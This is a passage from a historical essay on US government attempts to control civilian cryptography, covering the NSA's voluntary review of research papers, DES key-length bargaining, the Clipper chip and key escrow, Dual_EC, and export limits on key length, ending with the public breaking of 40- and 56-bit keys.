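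The group had nine members. The chairman, Werner Baum, had been chancellor of Davida's campus when the secrecy order arrived, and Davida represented the IEEE's computer society. Daniel Schwartz, the NSA's general counsel, represented the agency. Ira Michael Heyman, a law professor about to become chancellor of the University of California at Berkeley, served as cochairman. Jonathan Knight came from the American Association of University Professors, and the other four represented the IEEE and the main American societies for computing, mathematics and applied mathematics.

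None of the members obtained a security clearance for the work, so Schwartz could not show them the NSA's evidence. He asked them to accept provisionally, and on faith, that publishing cryptography might sometimes endanger national security. They were reluctant at first, but on May 29 they voted seven to one to consider a system of prior restraint, without yet deciding whether they wanted one. Cipher Deavours, the *Cryptologia* editor, who attended that meeting as an observer, complained that few of the members knew anything about cryptology and that some were current or former NSA consultants.

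The Study Group considered requiring authors to submit every paper on cryptography, as the NSA defined it, for review before publication. The NSA had also suggested criminal penalties after publication as an alternative to advance review. The group rejected the mandatory system partly because members felt unable to judge how much secrecy the country needed, and partly because they thought researchers were more likely to cooperate with a voluntary one. Inman had similarly told the House subcommittee that regulation would not work unless the people being regulated agreed to it. But the NSA had let the group know that it might still ask Congress for compulsory powers, so rejecting voluntary review could have led to mandatory review.

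A draft plan from September 1980 was, in its own words, "largely, but not completely, voluntary". Under it, a committee would have advised the NSA director on whether the government should try to stop publication of a disputed paper. The plan the Study Group approved in January 1981 left the decision to publish with the author and was to run for a two-year trial period.

### What authors and the NSA had to do

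The NSA was to consult the technical societies and then announce which areas of research it wanted to review. An author with a paper in one of these areas could send it to the NSA and a journal at the same time, so the review need not delay publication. The NSA promised to return the paper promptly and to explain "to the extent feasible" any change, cut or delay it wanted.

An author who disagreed with the NSA's request could take the matter to a committee of five people with high-level security clearances. The director of the NSA would appoint two of them and the president's science adviser the other three. The committee could only advise, so neither the NSA nor the author had to follow its recommendation. Authors and journals could also refuse to take part from the beginning.

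The NSA's duty to explain why it wanted a cut was likely to cause trouble, because the reason would often be secret too. If a paper described a weakness in a cipher that a foreign government was using, the NSA could hardly tell the author so. The committee addressed this by allowing outsiders with security clearances to examine the evidence on the author's behalf, but the author would still have had to trust people who could not repeat what they had seen.

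Earlier attempts at voluntary censorship in the United States had mixed results, as Pierce recounted. In the First World War the government asked reporters to follow its rules on military news, but publications that had not joined the scheme printed the information. A Commerce Department office set up in 1954 tried to persuade businesses not to send unclassified strategic data abroad, and largely failed. In the Second World War, by contrast, the press generally complied with a narrow code that named the kinds of military information useful to the enemy. The NSA was asking for cooperation in peacetime, and it could not be nearly as specific, because a precise list of sensitive topics would have shown foreign governments where to look.

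The professional societies gave the plan limited help. The American Mathematical Society agreed to forward the NSA's requests for papers but did not endorse them. The Association for Computing Machinery, the leading society in computer science, encouraged its authors to submit their papers to the NSA for review but did not ask whether they had.

### Davida's dissent

Davida was the only member to vote against the plan, and he wrote a minority report opposing any restraint. He objected partly because nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge usable in real systems. He had told the House subcommittee that microprocessors made the distinction especially weak in computer science, because someone could turn an almost abstract procedure into an encrypting machine overnight. An agency that tried to restrict only applications would therefore end up restricting theory too.

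He also feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review, and that the NSA would use the Study Group's report as evidence that the country needed controls. He cited the Justice Department's opinion against ITAR. He thought the public would gain much more from open research than the NSA would lose, and that the agency should do its job "in the old-fashioned way: stay ahead of others".

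The National Science Foundation's advisers agreed with much of this in their July 1981 report. They called the review unnecessary and unprecedented, and thought it would make American scientists less able and less willing to stay at the front of the field. They did not think cryptography threatened national security more than many other areas of basic research; it differed mainly in that the NSA had long controlled it.

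### The early record

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the Study Group's procedures, according to Wallerstein. It decided that two had implications for national security, and in both cases reached a settlement that satisfied everyone involved. Landau put the total at 35 and wrote that the NSA had suggested "minor changes" in two papers. The totals may come from different dates. Neither account mentions an appeal to the five-member committee.

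Pierce nevertheless concluded in 1984 that the system had failed because researchers would not cooperate. He relied on the journalist James Bamford, who had written that they had "all but officially" ignored it. Wallerstein's figures suggest that Bamford's claim was too strong. In a field of fewer than 100 papers a year, the 46 papers sent to the NSA over about a year and a half would be around a third of the output. Some of those probably came from MIT, which was sending its work to the NSA before the system existed. No one counted the papers that researchers did not send, so the rate of participation is unknown.

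The two disputed papers are also weak evidence that the review protected anything, because the public record does not show what the NSA wanted to remove from them or what harm it expected. Authors who submitted papers were presumably the most willing to accept a small change, and the NSA might have objected to more in the papers it never saw.

The NSA was not entirely satisfied either. It disliked the precedent and worried about simultaneous submission. Its main fear was a "blockbuster", a paper with a radical breakthrough that might reach the public before the agency could react, and it expected the danger to grow as more researchers entered the field. Voluntary review was poorly suited to this case, because a researcher with a breakthrough has the strongest reason to publish quickly and the least to gain from asking the NSA first. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists,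 an expert on government secrecy, told Corrigan-Gibbs that a researcher in this position is never a neutral judge of whether to publish. The NSA threatened to fall back on restrictive laws if cooperation stayed low.

Wallerstein doubted that other fields could easily copy the plan, because few had such a small research community, such a capable agency and so few troublesome papers.

### The Khufu and Khafre dispute

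The review continued after the two-year trial. In August 1989 Cynthia Beck, an NSA spokeswoman, said the agency approved about 93 percent of the papers it received. It therefore had some objection to about 7 percent, compared with roughly 4 percent in Wallerstein's early count. Beck did not say how many papers the agency had received or objected to.

Beck was responding to a dispute over a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of the two students who had stood beside Hellman on stage at Cornell. Merkle now worked at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto. His paper described two ciphers, Khufu and Khafre, that ran quickly as ordinary software when most encryption needed expensive equipment. *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* reported that Merkle's paper also discussed the design of S-boxes, the tables that a cipher uses to replace one group of bits with another. The NSA had restricted information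 about how the designers of the Data Encryption Standard chose its S-boxes.

Xerox said it had shown the paper to government officials to get a license to export a computer program. Its executives said the NSA then told them it would prefer that they not publish. Beck said the NSA had no record of a review. Both accounts could be true if the paper reached the agency through the export office and never entered the voluntary review program, but neither side produced documents.

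Xerox did not publish. William Spencer, its vice president for research, called this a business decision that had nothing to do with pressure from the NSA. John Gilmore, a computer consultant in San Francisco, said people close to Xerox had told him that the company feared losing the agency's business. Whichever account is right, Xerox had more to lose than a tenured professor did by refusing a request from the NSA, because it needed export licenses and had the government as a customer.

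Merkle had given copies to several colleagues for comment. One of them objected to the restriction and passed the paper to Gilmore, who sent it over Usenet to more than 8,000 computer sites around the world. Merkle wrote to the sites to say he disagreed with what Gilmore had done. Gilmore had broken no criminal law, and Xerox said it would not sue him.

The Study Group had designed its plan for authors and journals, assuming that a paper became public when a journal printed it and that the NSA could deal with the author before then. By 1989 anyone with a copy and a network connection could publish a paper, including a colleague the author had asked for comments. Simultaneous submission made this more likely, because other people already had copies while the NSA was reading its own.

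### How the review lapsed

Accounts conflict on how the review ended. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that researchers used it for about a decade and that it then "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had multiplied. The plan had relied on the field staying small. The National Research Council, however, wrote in 1996 that the procedure was still in effect. Possibly the NSA went on accepting papers after most authors had stopped sending them.

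The National Research Council also found that the NSA had asked for few changes, with seemingly no lasting effect on academic research. The growth of the field supports this. But the finding does not cover papers that authors quietly abandoned, or work at companies such as Xerox. In 1989 Davida still maintained that the NSA had "bullied the academic community", and said the United States led the world in cryptographic research yet had no products to show for it.

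### Classified or unrestricted

By the early 1980s the argument about openness extended well beyond cryptography, because the Reagan administration was trying to stop the flow of American technology to the Soviet Union. The National Academy of Sciences examined the problem in *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), which included Wallerstein's study of cryptography as an appendix. According to a later summary by the National Research Council, the Academy concluded that a policy of "security through secrecy" would discourage scientific work and weaken American technology, eventually harming national security. It recommended limiting the use of contract clauses to control scientific information.

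President Reagan adopted a broader rule in September 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189. It covered federally funded fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. These results were to remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security required control, the government had to classify the work, and agencies were supposed to decide whether to do so before awarding a grant. The directive left little room for unclassified university research that scientists could publish only with an agency's permission.

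The directive did not protect companies that paid for their own research, as Xerox had. It also made an exception for restrictions that Congress had written into law, so it left the export controls on encryption in place. The George W. Bush administration confirmed in November 2001 that the directive remained in effect, and it was still federal policy in 2024.

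## Technical standards as a means of control

Secrecy orders, grant clauses and paper reviews targeted researchers. The government also used technical standards to influence which ciphers companies built into their products, while letting the research go ahead.

### How a standard steers a market

A federal encryption standard binds federal agencies at most, and any company may use something else. But an encryption device is useless unless the device at the other end works the same way, so each buyer wants what the others have. Most buyers can't judge a cipher and have to rely on someone who can. Corrigan-Gibbs noted that vendors hesitate to build in methods outside the federal standards, because such methods are harder to deploy and less likely to sell.

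The National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency in the Commerce Department, had the authority to set computer standards for federal purchasing. When it decided that the government needed a cipher for unclassified data, it asked the NSA for help. Johnson's internal NSA history shows that once the agency had decided to take part, its staff discussed how to limit the damage to codebreaking. They saw that a single influential cipher might drive out its competitors and leave the NSA with fewer systems to worry about.

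### The bargain over 56 bits

The Bureau's first public request for a cipher, in May 1973, drew few responses, and the NSA began to design one itself. Then Howard Rosenblum, the agency's deputy director for research and engineering, learned that Walter Tuchman of IBM was adapting the company's Lucifer cipher for general use. The NSA gave Tuchman a security clearance and worked with him on the design. IBM submitted its cipher after a second request in August 1974, and the Bureau chose it in consultation with the NSA. It became the Data Encryption Standard, or DES.

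IBM's original version of the Data Encryption Standard had a 128-bit key, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The key was down to 64 bits when the NSA tried to persuade IBM to cut it to 48, and the two settled on 56. At a billion keys a second, trying every key would take a little over three days for 48 bits and 585 years for 64. Searching all 56-bit keys takes 256 times as long as searching all 48-bit keys, and 1/256 as long as searching all 64-bit keys.

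Diffie and Hellman did not know about this bargaining, but they knew the key's length and campaigned publicly for a longer one. In August 1976 the Bureau held a workshop on what it would cost to build a machine that tried every key. Bureau officials said their existing computers would need 17,000 years. Most participants thought special equipment would cost $10–12 million, take two to ten years to build, and need between six months and ten years to try every key. One scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day. The Bureau kept the 56-bit key and promised to reevaluate the standard every five years.

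Some critics also suspected a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that only the NSA could use. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence investigated this along with the Meyer letter. Its published summary, *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978), cleared the NSA of tampering with the design and said that IBM had made all the decisions, but also that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient". The overwhelming majority of the scientists the committee consulted thought the cipher more than adequate for at least five to ten years, and the NSA had recommended it to the Federal Reserve for transferring funds.

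In his January 1979 speech, Inman called it "totally false" that the NSA had tampered with the standard to weaken it. Corrigan-Gibbs judged this misleading, if not incorrect, given the declassified history. The Senate had already disclosed that the NSA favored a shorter key, and the history showed that the agency had asked for a much shorter one than it got. Inman later acknowledged to Corrigan-Gibbs that the NSA wanted a cipher that would protect individuals and companies from their competitors, but not from a country determined and able to break it.

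Hellman was right that the key was too short, but he was wrong to suspect the rest of the design. By 1998, a custom-built machine costing about $130,000 could find a key in days, according to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*. Hellman later regretted how he had conducted the dispute. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that he had listened to his ego instead of trying to understand both sides.

### A hidden improvement

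The NSA also affected the cipher's substitution tables, the S-boxes. At a second workshop, in September 1977, experts found DES sound but complained that they could not assess it fully because IBM would not disclose all the design criteria. IBM replied that the NSA's testing had revealed sensitive information, which the agency had asked the company not to discuss.

Some of the changes the NSA suggested appear to have strengthened DES against differential cryptanalysis, the National Research Council reported, although the secrecy about the S-boxes had looked like a cover for a trapdoor. In differential cryptanalysis, a codebreaker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the differences pass through the cipher. This can reveal the key with less work than trying every possible key. Few people knew of the method in the 1970s, and explaining the S-boxes would have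 revealed it. Academic researchers did not publish it until about 1990.

The two changes fit together if the NSA wanted a cipher that only a rich government could break. Closing the shortcuts stopped clever attackers with little money, while the short key let anyone who could afford enough hardware break the cipher. Outsiders saw only the short key and a refusal to explain the tables, so the NSA got no credit for its improvement.

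### A standard the NSA could not take back

Banks and other businesses adopted DES widely. By 1986 the NSA had certified more than 400 products that used it, and many private standards were based on it. That year the agency announced that from 1988 it would stop certifying DES products for government use and would supply its own secret designs instead. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Defending Secrets, Sharing Data* (1987), a study for Congress, reported that industry worried such designs might let the NSA eavesdrop on corporate communications. Banks also faced the cost of replacing equipment that worked.

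Congress responded with the Computer Security Act of 1987, which made the Bureau responsible for civilian computer security standards and reduced the NSA to an adviser. The Bureau, soon renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recertified DES in 1988 and 1993. Buyers' loyalty to DES, which had made the standard useful to the NSA, now prevented the agency from replacing it. But that loyalty also kept the 56-bit key in use beyond the five to ten years that the Senate's experts had vouched for.

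The NSA kept its influence. In 1989 the NSA and NIST agreed that a joint working group would review security techniques for civilian systems before NIST made them public. Two years later NIST proposed a standard for digital signatures that an NSA employee had designed. It was incompatible with RSA's signature technology, which Apple, IBM, Microsoft and others had already bought (Landau, Kent et al., *Codes, Keys and Conflicts*, 1994). Government officials told the National Research Council that they passed over RSA partly because it could also encrypt messages, and also because it was patented and the government wanted to keep the cost of signatures down. NIST's method was designed only for signing, so businesses that adopted it would not get strong encryption with it. NIST first proposed a 512-bit key, which earlier research had described as only marginally secure, and allowed keys of up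 to 1,024 bits after public criticism.

### How the Clipper chip worked

In 1992 AT&T announced a device to encrypt calls on an ordinary telephone. Two of these devices established a key by Diffie and Hellman's method and then encrypted the conversation with DES. Companies had sold voice scramblers before, but this was the first mass-market one from a major corporation, and the government feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The NSA hurriedly drew up an alternative, and officials persuaded AT&T to adopt it. In return, the government agreed to buy a significant number of the new devices, which sold for more than $1,000 each. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) reports that AT&T recalled the DES version.

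The White House announced the alternative, the Clipper chip, on April 16, 1993. It used key escrow, a design that keeps a copy of each decryption key for government access. The chip encrypted calls with Skipjack, a secret NSA cipher whose 80-bit key would take about 16 million times as many guesses to find by brute force as a DES key. Officials told the National Research Council that they had considered doing nothing, which might make wiretaps useless, and promoting weak encryption, which would leave honest users exposed. They thought escrow would avoid both problems.

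The manufacturer gave every chip a serial number and a permanent secret key, called the unit key. The government kept this key in two parts, one at NIST and one at the Treasury Department. Each part was a string of bits as long as the key. To recover the key, the government would compare the two parts bit by bit, writing 0 where they agreed and 1 where they differed. For example, the parts 1011 and 0110 give 1101. A thief who stole one part would learn nothing about the key, because the other part could be anything.

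The two telephones agreed on a new session key for each call. Before the conversation began, each chip sent a 128-bit string called the law enforcement access field. This field contained the chip's 32-bit serial number, the 80-bit session key encrypted with the unit key, and a 16-bit checksum, computed from other data, that let the receiving chip detect an invalid field. Before sending the field, the chip encrypted all of it with a "family key" that all Clipper chips shared.

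Police who intercepted such a call would send a recording to the FBI, which had a device that could decrypt the field with the family key and read the chip's serial number. The two agencies would then release their parts of that chip's unit key if the police had legal authorization for the wiretap. With the reassembled unit key, the FBI could decrypt the session key and then both sides of the conversation. The same unit key could be used to decrypt any other call made with that chip, so users depended on investigators to erase it when the authorization expired. Justice Department procedures required investigators to stop using the key at that point, but a violation was not grounds for excluding the evidence against a defendant.

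NIST adopted the Clipper system as a voluntary federal standard in February 1994, although almost all the written comments it had received were hostile. No one had to buy a Clipper telephone, but anyone who wanted to talk securely to a Clipper user through the chip had to accept escrow. Landau and colleagues wrote that adoption by a large agency could extend this effect. For example, if the Internal Revenue Service chose Clipper, people who wanted to protect their electronic tax filings might have to use it too.

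### Blaze and the 16-bit checksum

The government kept Skipjack secret so that foreign adversaries would not learn from it. Secrecy also made it harder to build a compatible device without the access field. NIST invited a few outside experts to examine the cipher, and they found no shortcut for breaking it in the limited time they had.

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, studied how the chip forced users to send the access field. The NSA had lent him sample cards containing a related chip and agreed that he could publish his findings. He could not see inside the chip, but he could feed it data and observe what it accepted. It would not decrypt a message until it had received a valid field. It also rejected a field from an earlier session and a field with a single bit changed.

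The receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not check whether the field really contained the session key. It could verify only the checksum. The checksum was 16 bits long, so a random string had about one chance in 65,536 of passing. Someone with a chip and a computer could try random strings until the chip accepted one. Skipjack would still fully protect the resulting call or message, and a legitimate chip at the other end would decrypt it normally, but the police would find nothing useful in the access field. With a 32-bit checksum, the search would have taken about four billion attempts.

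Blaze's paper reached the front page of the *New York Times* in June 1994. NIST (1994) answered that the technology still met its basic objective of giving users very secure communications while letting police carry out lawful wiretaps. Landau and colleagues thought Blaze's method would work readily for electronic mail but probably not for the secure telephones then on sale, because it required too much computation in advance. It was also easier for criminals to encrypt a message with another system.

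The finding exposed a weakness in the government's review of the design. The invited experts had examined the cipher, which Blaze did not break. He found the flaw in the mechanism that was supposed to guarantee government access, which was the reason for building the chip. He needed only the chip's ordinary interface to find it. Public review before the standard took effect might have caught the problem. The NSA deserves some credit for giving a skeptic the hardware and letting him publish, although NIST had already approved the design by then.

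### The case for escrow

Federal law had allowed police to tap telephones with a court's permission since 1968, and the FBI warned that new technology was eroding this power. In February 1994 its director, Louis Freeh, said that technology had already prevented several hundred authorized surveillances. The next month he told Congress that an informal survey had found 91 recent court orders that police could not fully carry out. According to Landau and colleagues, the main causes were cellular telephones, in 30 cases, and features such as call forwarding, in 29. These were problems with intercepting calls, and escrow would not have solved them. Freeh was also arguing for a separate bill to require telephone companies to make their networks easier to tap. The case for Clipper relied mostly on a forecast that encryption would spread to criminals.

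Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, was the best-known academic supporter of escrow and had helped review Skipjack. She argued that widespread encryption without escrow would let criminals evade lawful wiretaps. Supporters also pointed out that most telephone calls had no protection, so a Clipper user would gain security against everyone except an official with a court order. They expected escrow to leave an electronic record each time an agency obtained a key, which would make illegal government wiretaps easier to detect.

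The forecast did not come true in the first decade after the government gave up on escrow. Blaze cited the official count for 2010, when police encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps and it did not prevent them from obtaining evidence in any of the six. He thought investigators had adapted by collecting messages from the computers where people wrote or read them. The large messaging services did not yet encrypt conversations by default in 2010, so the count doesn't show whether the FBI was wrong in the long run.

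### Objections and a lack of buyers

The National Research Council's committee accepted that escrow would be better than no encryption, but judged it worse than ordinary strong encryption because escrow deliberately adds a way in that people and procedures must then guard. The thirteen of its sixteen members who held security clearances concluded that the public could debate cryptography policy reasonably without the classified details. Their conclusion undercut the NSA lawyer's appeal to secret evidence before the Study Group in 1980.

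The National Research Council advised the government to try escrow in its own agencies and stop promoting it aggressively. Its main reason was that nobody yet knew whether customers wanted escrow or in what form. Nobody had run such a system on a large scale either, and the people with most to hide would be the most motivated to avoid it. Imposing one solution could also distort a fast-changing market to meet a need that might never arise.

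By then the government was promoting a software version, later called key recovery, in which approved private companies could hold the keys. The government offered easier export for such products if their keys were no longer than 64 bits. Under draft rules of November 1995, these products could exchange encrypted messages only with other products that met the same rules. The government was again counting on compatibility to spread its design, but this restriction probably made the design less attractive, because customers who bought it could not exchange encrypted messages with people using ordinary encryption.

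Eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Abelson, Anderson, Blaze, Diffie and Rivest, examined these plans in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1997). They asked what providing government access would involve, leaving aside whether the government should have it. Police wanted keys quickly, at any hour and without the user's knowledge, so the companies holding the keys would always have to be ready to release them. A bribed employee or an intruder could then expose many customers at once. A telephone can destroy its session key after each call so that nobody can steal it later, but a recovery system has to preserve a way to recover that key. The system would also have to serve millions of users and thousands of products, and the group concluded that nobody knew how to build one securely on that scale.

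Few customers bought Clipper. By early 1996 AT&T had sold between 10,000 and 15,000 of its telephone security devices in four models, only two of which contained the chip. Federal agencies were the main buyers of the model that offered only Clipper encryption. AT&T did not hide the chip, but its product literature did not feature it, and customers had to know enough to ask about it. According to Blaze, no other company brought a full product based on Clipper to market.

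Blaze thought escrow would have failed even without the flaw he found, because software could encrypt at almost no extra cost, while Clipper required a special chip. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* lists scholars' other explanations: the spread of public knowledge about cryptography, legal challenges, disagreement between Congress and the White House, and industry's fear of losing foreign sales. It notes that earlier research did little to establish how much each contributed. The comparison with DES supports Blaze's emphasis on the market. DES had a published design, and buyers who needed encryption had few good alternatives. Clipper had to compete with DES, its cipher was secret, and the government held the keys.

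### Dual_EC

The government had given up on escrow by the end of the 1990s, but the NSA kept helping NIST write standards. In 2006 NIST recommended four random number generators, including Dual_EC, which came from the NSA. Encryption programs use such generators to produce keys, so anyone who can predict a generator's output can work out the keys, however long they are.

Dual_EC relied on two fixed mathematical constants. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret number linking them. With that number and a short sample of the generator's output, an eavesdropper could predict all later output. Shumow and Ferguson could not tell whether anyone had the number, and NIST left the generator in the standard. RSA Security, the company that sold the MIT group's technology, had made Dual_EC the default generator in a widely used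 software toolkit.

In September 2013 newspapers reported that the NSA had worked to insert weaknesses into encryption standards, citing documents leaked by its former contractor Edward Snowden. The *New York Times* connected this to Dual_EC. That month NIST advised people to stop using the generator, which it later removed from the standard. Nobody has published the secret number, so the evidence that the NSA had it is strong but circumstantial.

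Anyone could see that DES had a short key, and the government had announced Clipper's access feature. The suspected weakness in Dual_EC was hidden, and it worked only as long as people trusted NIST. In 2014 a panel of outside experts that included Rivest told NIST that it needed enough cryptographers of its own to assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. Cryptographers also began to question other NIST standards that the NSA had helped write, including some in which nobody had found a flaw.

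## Export licenses and limits on key length

American companies could sell encryption of any strength inside the United States, but they needed the government's permission to sell it abroad. Because they made about half their sales to foreign customers, few could afford to build products they couldn't export. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, wrote that after failing to control research and publication, the government soon realized it could still control which products people used.

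### How a company got permission

The government kept two lists of controlled exports. The State Department ran the Munitions List under ITAR, and until 1983 every cryptographic product was on it. The Commerce Department ran the Commerce Control List, which covered dual-use goods such as vehicles and copying machines.

*Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of the National Research Council's study of cryptography policy, explains why companies much preferred to deal with the Commerce Department rather than the State Department. State normally licensed one product for one foreign customer at a time. It had no deadline, could refuse a license on the broad ground of the national interest, and could ignore the fact that a foreign company sold the same thing. Commerce had to decide within 120 days, needed specific grounds for a refusal, and had to consider foreign competition. Courts could review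 Commerce's decisions but not State's. Commerce also let companies export many goods without prior approval.

A company that wanted its product taken off the Munitions List asked the State Department to rule on which department had jurisdiction over it. If the State Department transferred the product to the Commerce Department, the government reviewed it only once, and the company could then sell it widely. The State Department usually transferred only the object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and that is hard to alter. The source code, which programmers write and can easily change, stayed on the Munitions List.

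The NSA advised both departments on whether an export would harm national security. Companies usually talked to the agency before they applied and negotiated the changes they would have to make. Officials told the National Research Council's committee that they approved nearly all applications, most within a few weeks. Companies replied that these figures left out the months of negotiation, and that they never applied to export products the NSA had already told them would be rejected. If so, the approval rate is a poor measure of how strict the controls were. One company had waited more than a year for permission to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices, although its government contacts had said the request would be no problem.

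The NSA would not promise a license for a product that did not exist yet, so a company had to build the product first and risk a refusal. The State Department could also refuse for its own reasons. It held up encryption for an American bank's branch in China because of China's human rights record, and the contract went to a Swiss firm. The government also claimed control over programs that contained no encryption but had an interface for adding it, although ITAR did not mention such interfaces.

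### The 40-bit limit

The government gradually made exceptions. By 1990 it had moved licensing of products that only verified identities or detected tampering to the Commerce Department. Banks could get encryption of any strength for money transactions, and foreign subsidiaries of American firms could usually get a license for encryption stronger than the general limit.

In 1992 the government created a fast route to export approval for mass-market software. Diffie and Landau described it as a deal between the NSA, the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security. The NSA's chronology calls it an agreement with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group. A program qualified if it used a 40-bit key with RC2 or RC4, two ciphers whose designs RSA Data Security kept secret. Any public key used to exchange that key could have at most 512 bits, and the program could not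 let users change the encryption.

To check a program, the State Department sent the company a random key and some test data. The company encrypted the data with its product and returned the result. If the result matched the correct answer, the product moved to the Commerce Department automatically. The State Department had announced these conditions in a newsletter, so it could change them without asking for public comment.

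The National Research Council's committee could find no analysis that justified 40 bits and thought the number was most likely a political compromise. A 40-bit key offers little protection against someone who wants to read one particular message, but it hinders an agency that scans millions. Diffie and Landau explained that interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record, and encryption hides the content needed for that selection. When few people encrypt, the agency can record every encrypted message. If even a few percent of the world's traffic had used 40-bit keys, the agency would have run out of storage. Allowing 40-bit exports in 1992 was therefore a real concession by the NSA, even though customers got a weak product.

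### Domestic and export versions

Netscape produced two versions of its Web browser, the leading one of the mid-1990s. The version it sold in boxes in the United States and Canada could use 128-bit keys, but the version it offered over the Internet used 40-bit keys because foreigners could download it. Downloading was so much easier than buying a box that most American users had the weak version too. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. Americans could replace it with a stronger one, but the National Research Council's committee expected many would not.

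Writing a second version of the encryption cost relatively little. Marketing, manufacturing and supporting two products that had to work with each other cost more. Selling a stronger version at home also showed foreign customers that theirs was weaker. Many companies therefore sold everybody the same product, with encryption weak enough to export.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, the Clinton administration tried to use the export rules to influence what Americans could buy, because most companies did not want to pay for separate domestic and export versions. The FBI told the National Research Council's committee that export controls may well have slowed the spread of encryption products inside the United States. Congress had never voted to restrict those products, so the administration was using trade rules to achieve part of what would otherwise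 have required a law.

### The case for the controls

Senior intelligence officials told the committee that encryption would inevitably reduce their ability to intercept communications, and that they wanted to delay this. The government also learned in detail how American products worked, because companies had to explain them to get export licenses.

Supporters of the controls pointed out that businesses abroad still used little encryption, and that much of the traffic the United States intercepted was not encrypted. American companies dominated the world software market, so restricting their products slowed the spread of encryption everywhere. Critics cited surveys that found hundreds of foreign encryption products, but few of these were part of the general-purpose software that most people used. People could also download free encryption programs, but these were less convenient and had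 no established company behind them. The government worried that 20 million users of a strong program abroad might do a lot of harm to interception, while a few copies would do little.

The committee accepted that the controls had slowed the use of encryption abroad, but added that major powers used their own ciphers, which American export law could not affect. Few Americans used encryption either, so low demand was probably part of the explanation. The export rules had weakened American products as well, however, which makes this comparison less informative. Diffie and Landau wanted the remaining rules loosened, but judged that the controls had succeeded for forty of their fifty years. The government never published an estimate of how much intelligence it would lose without the controls.

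### 56-bit exports in exchange for key recovery

In 1996 the National Research Council's committee recommended that companies be able to export DES products easily. Late that year President Clinton moved nonmilitary encryption from the State Department's export control list to the Commerce Department's. The staff who handled the licenses moved with it, and many people expected more change in form than in substance. The Justice Department and the FBI joined the review of license applications for the first time.

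During 1997 and 1998 the administration let a company export 56-bit DES products if it promised to develop key recovery, the successor to key escrow. Products that already had key recovery could use keys of any length. In a news report that geeman (1997) reposted to a mailing list, William Reinsch, the undersecretary of commerce in charge of the policy, said that his department received more than 100 license applications worth over $500 million in the first seven months. By the summer of 1998 the department had approved about 55 company plans for key recovery. Reinsch told Briney (1998), in *Crypto's Key Man*, that companies were developing key recovery because they saw a market, not just because the government asked.

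The approvals are poor evidence of a market for key recovery, because a company had to submit a plan to get its license. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, doubted that many of the companies would keep their promises and noted that few mentioned key recovery in their advertising. It also saw that the offer depended on DES's good reputation. Companies had little reason to promise anything for the right to export a 56-bit key if customers thought it was unsafe.

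### Breaking keys in public

From 1995, outsiders tested the exportable key lengths by finding keys themselves, mostly in response to public challenges.

| Date | Key | Equipment | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1995 | 40-bit | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers in France | 8 days |
| January 1996 | 40-bit | One $83,000 graphics computer | 8 days |
| June 1997 | 56-bit | 78,000 computers on the Internet | 96 days |
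| February 1998 | 56-bit | Tens of thousands of computers on the Internet | 39 days |
| July 1998 | 56-bit | One purpose-built machine costing under $250,000 | 56 hours |
| January 1999 | 56-bit | The same machine and nearly 100,000 personal computers | 22 hours 15 minutes |

In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French institute INRIA, recovered the name and address from a mock order sent to Netscape's online shop. He said many people had access to as much computing power as he had used. An MIT undergraduate did the same on a single computer in January 1996.

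The Electronic Frontier Foundation built the 1998 machine. John Gilmore, who had circulated Merkle's paper in 1989, led the project, and Paul Kocher of Cryptography Research was the principal designer. An ordinary personal computer controlled 1,536 custom chips containing more than 37,000 search units. Each unit tried keys in numerical order, decrypting a small piece of the message with each key and checking whether the result looked like text. When it did, the personal computer tested that key more strictly.

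The foundation reported a speed of 88 billion keys a second, and Rambus' *DES Key Search*, a later page about the machine, gives 92 billion. At 90 billion keys a second:

- A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and the machine could try them all in 12 seconds.
- A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many, which would take about 9 days.
- A 64-bit key would take about six and a half years.
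- A 128-bit key would take about 10^20 years.

A search finds the key halfway through on average, so the machine needed four or five days for a typical 56-bit key. It won the July 1998 contest in 56 hours because it happened to find the key after trying about a quarter of the possibilities. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Cracking DES*, the machine and the personal computers working with it were testing 245 billion keys a second when they found another key in January 1999.

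Researchers already knew that a machine could break DES. In 1993, Michael Wiener of Bell Northern Research had published a detailed design for a million-dollar machine that would find a DES key in three and a half hours on average. Gilmore's group thought people would go on trusting DES until someone showed them a working machine. The group published the full design of its machine in a printed book, because putting it on the Internet might have broken the export rules.

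### How officials answered

The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Overview* of the project quotes what officials had told Congress before the machine existed. In June 1997 the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, told a closed House hearing that linking thousands of computers for four months to read one message would not help in a kidnapping. William Crowell, the NSA's deputy director, said that 78,000 computers had recently taken 96 days to break a 56-bit key, and that the same computers would need 7,000 years to break a 64-bit key. The correct figure is about 67 years, since eight more bits multiply the work by 256, so Crowell's estimate was too high by a factor of about a hundred. In March 1998 Robert Litt of the Justice Department told a Senate subcommittee that decrypting a single message had taken 14,000 computers more than four months, and that the FBI did not have such resources.

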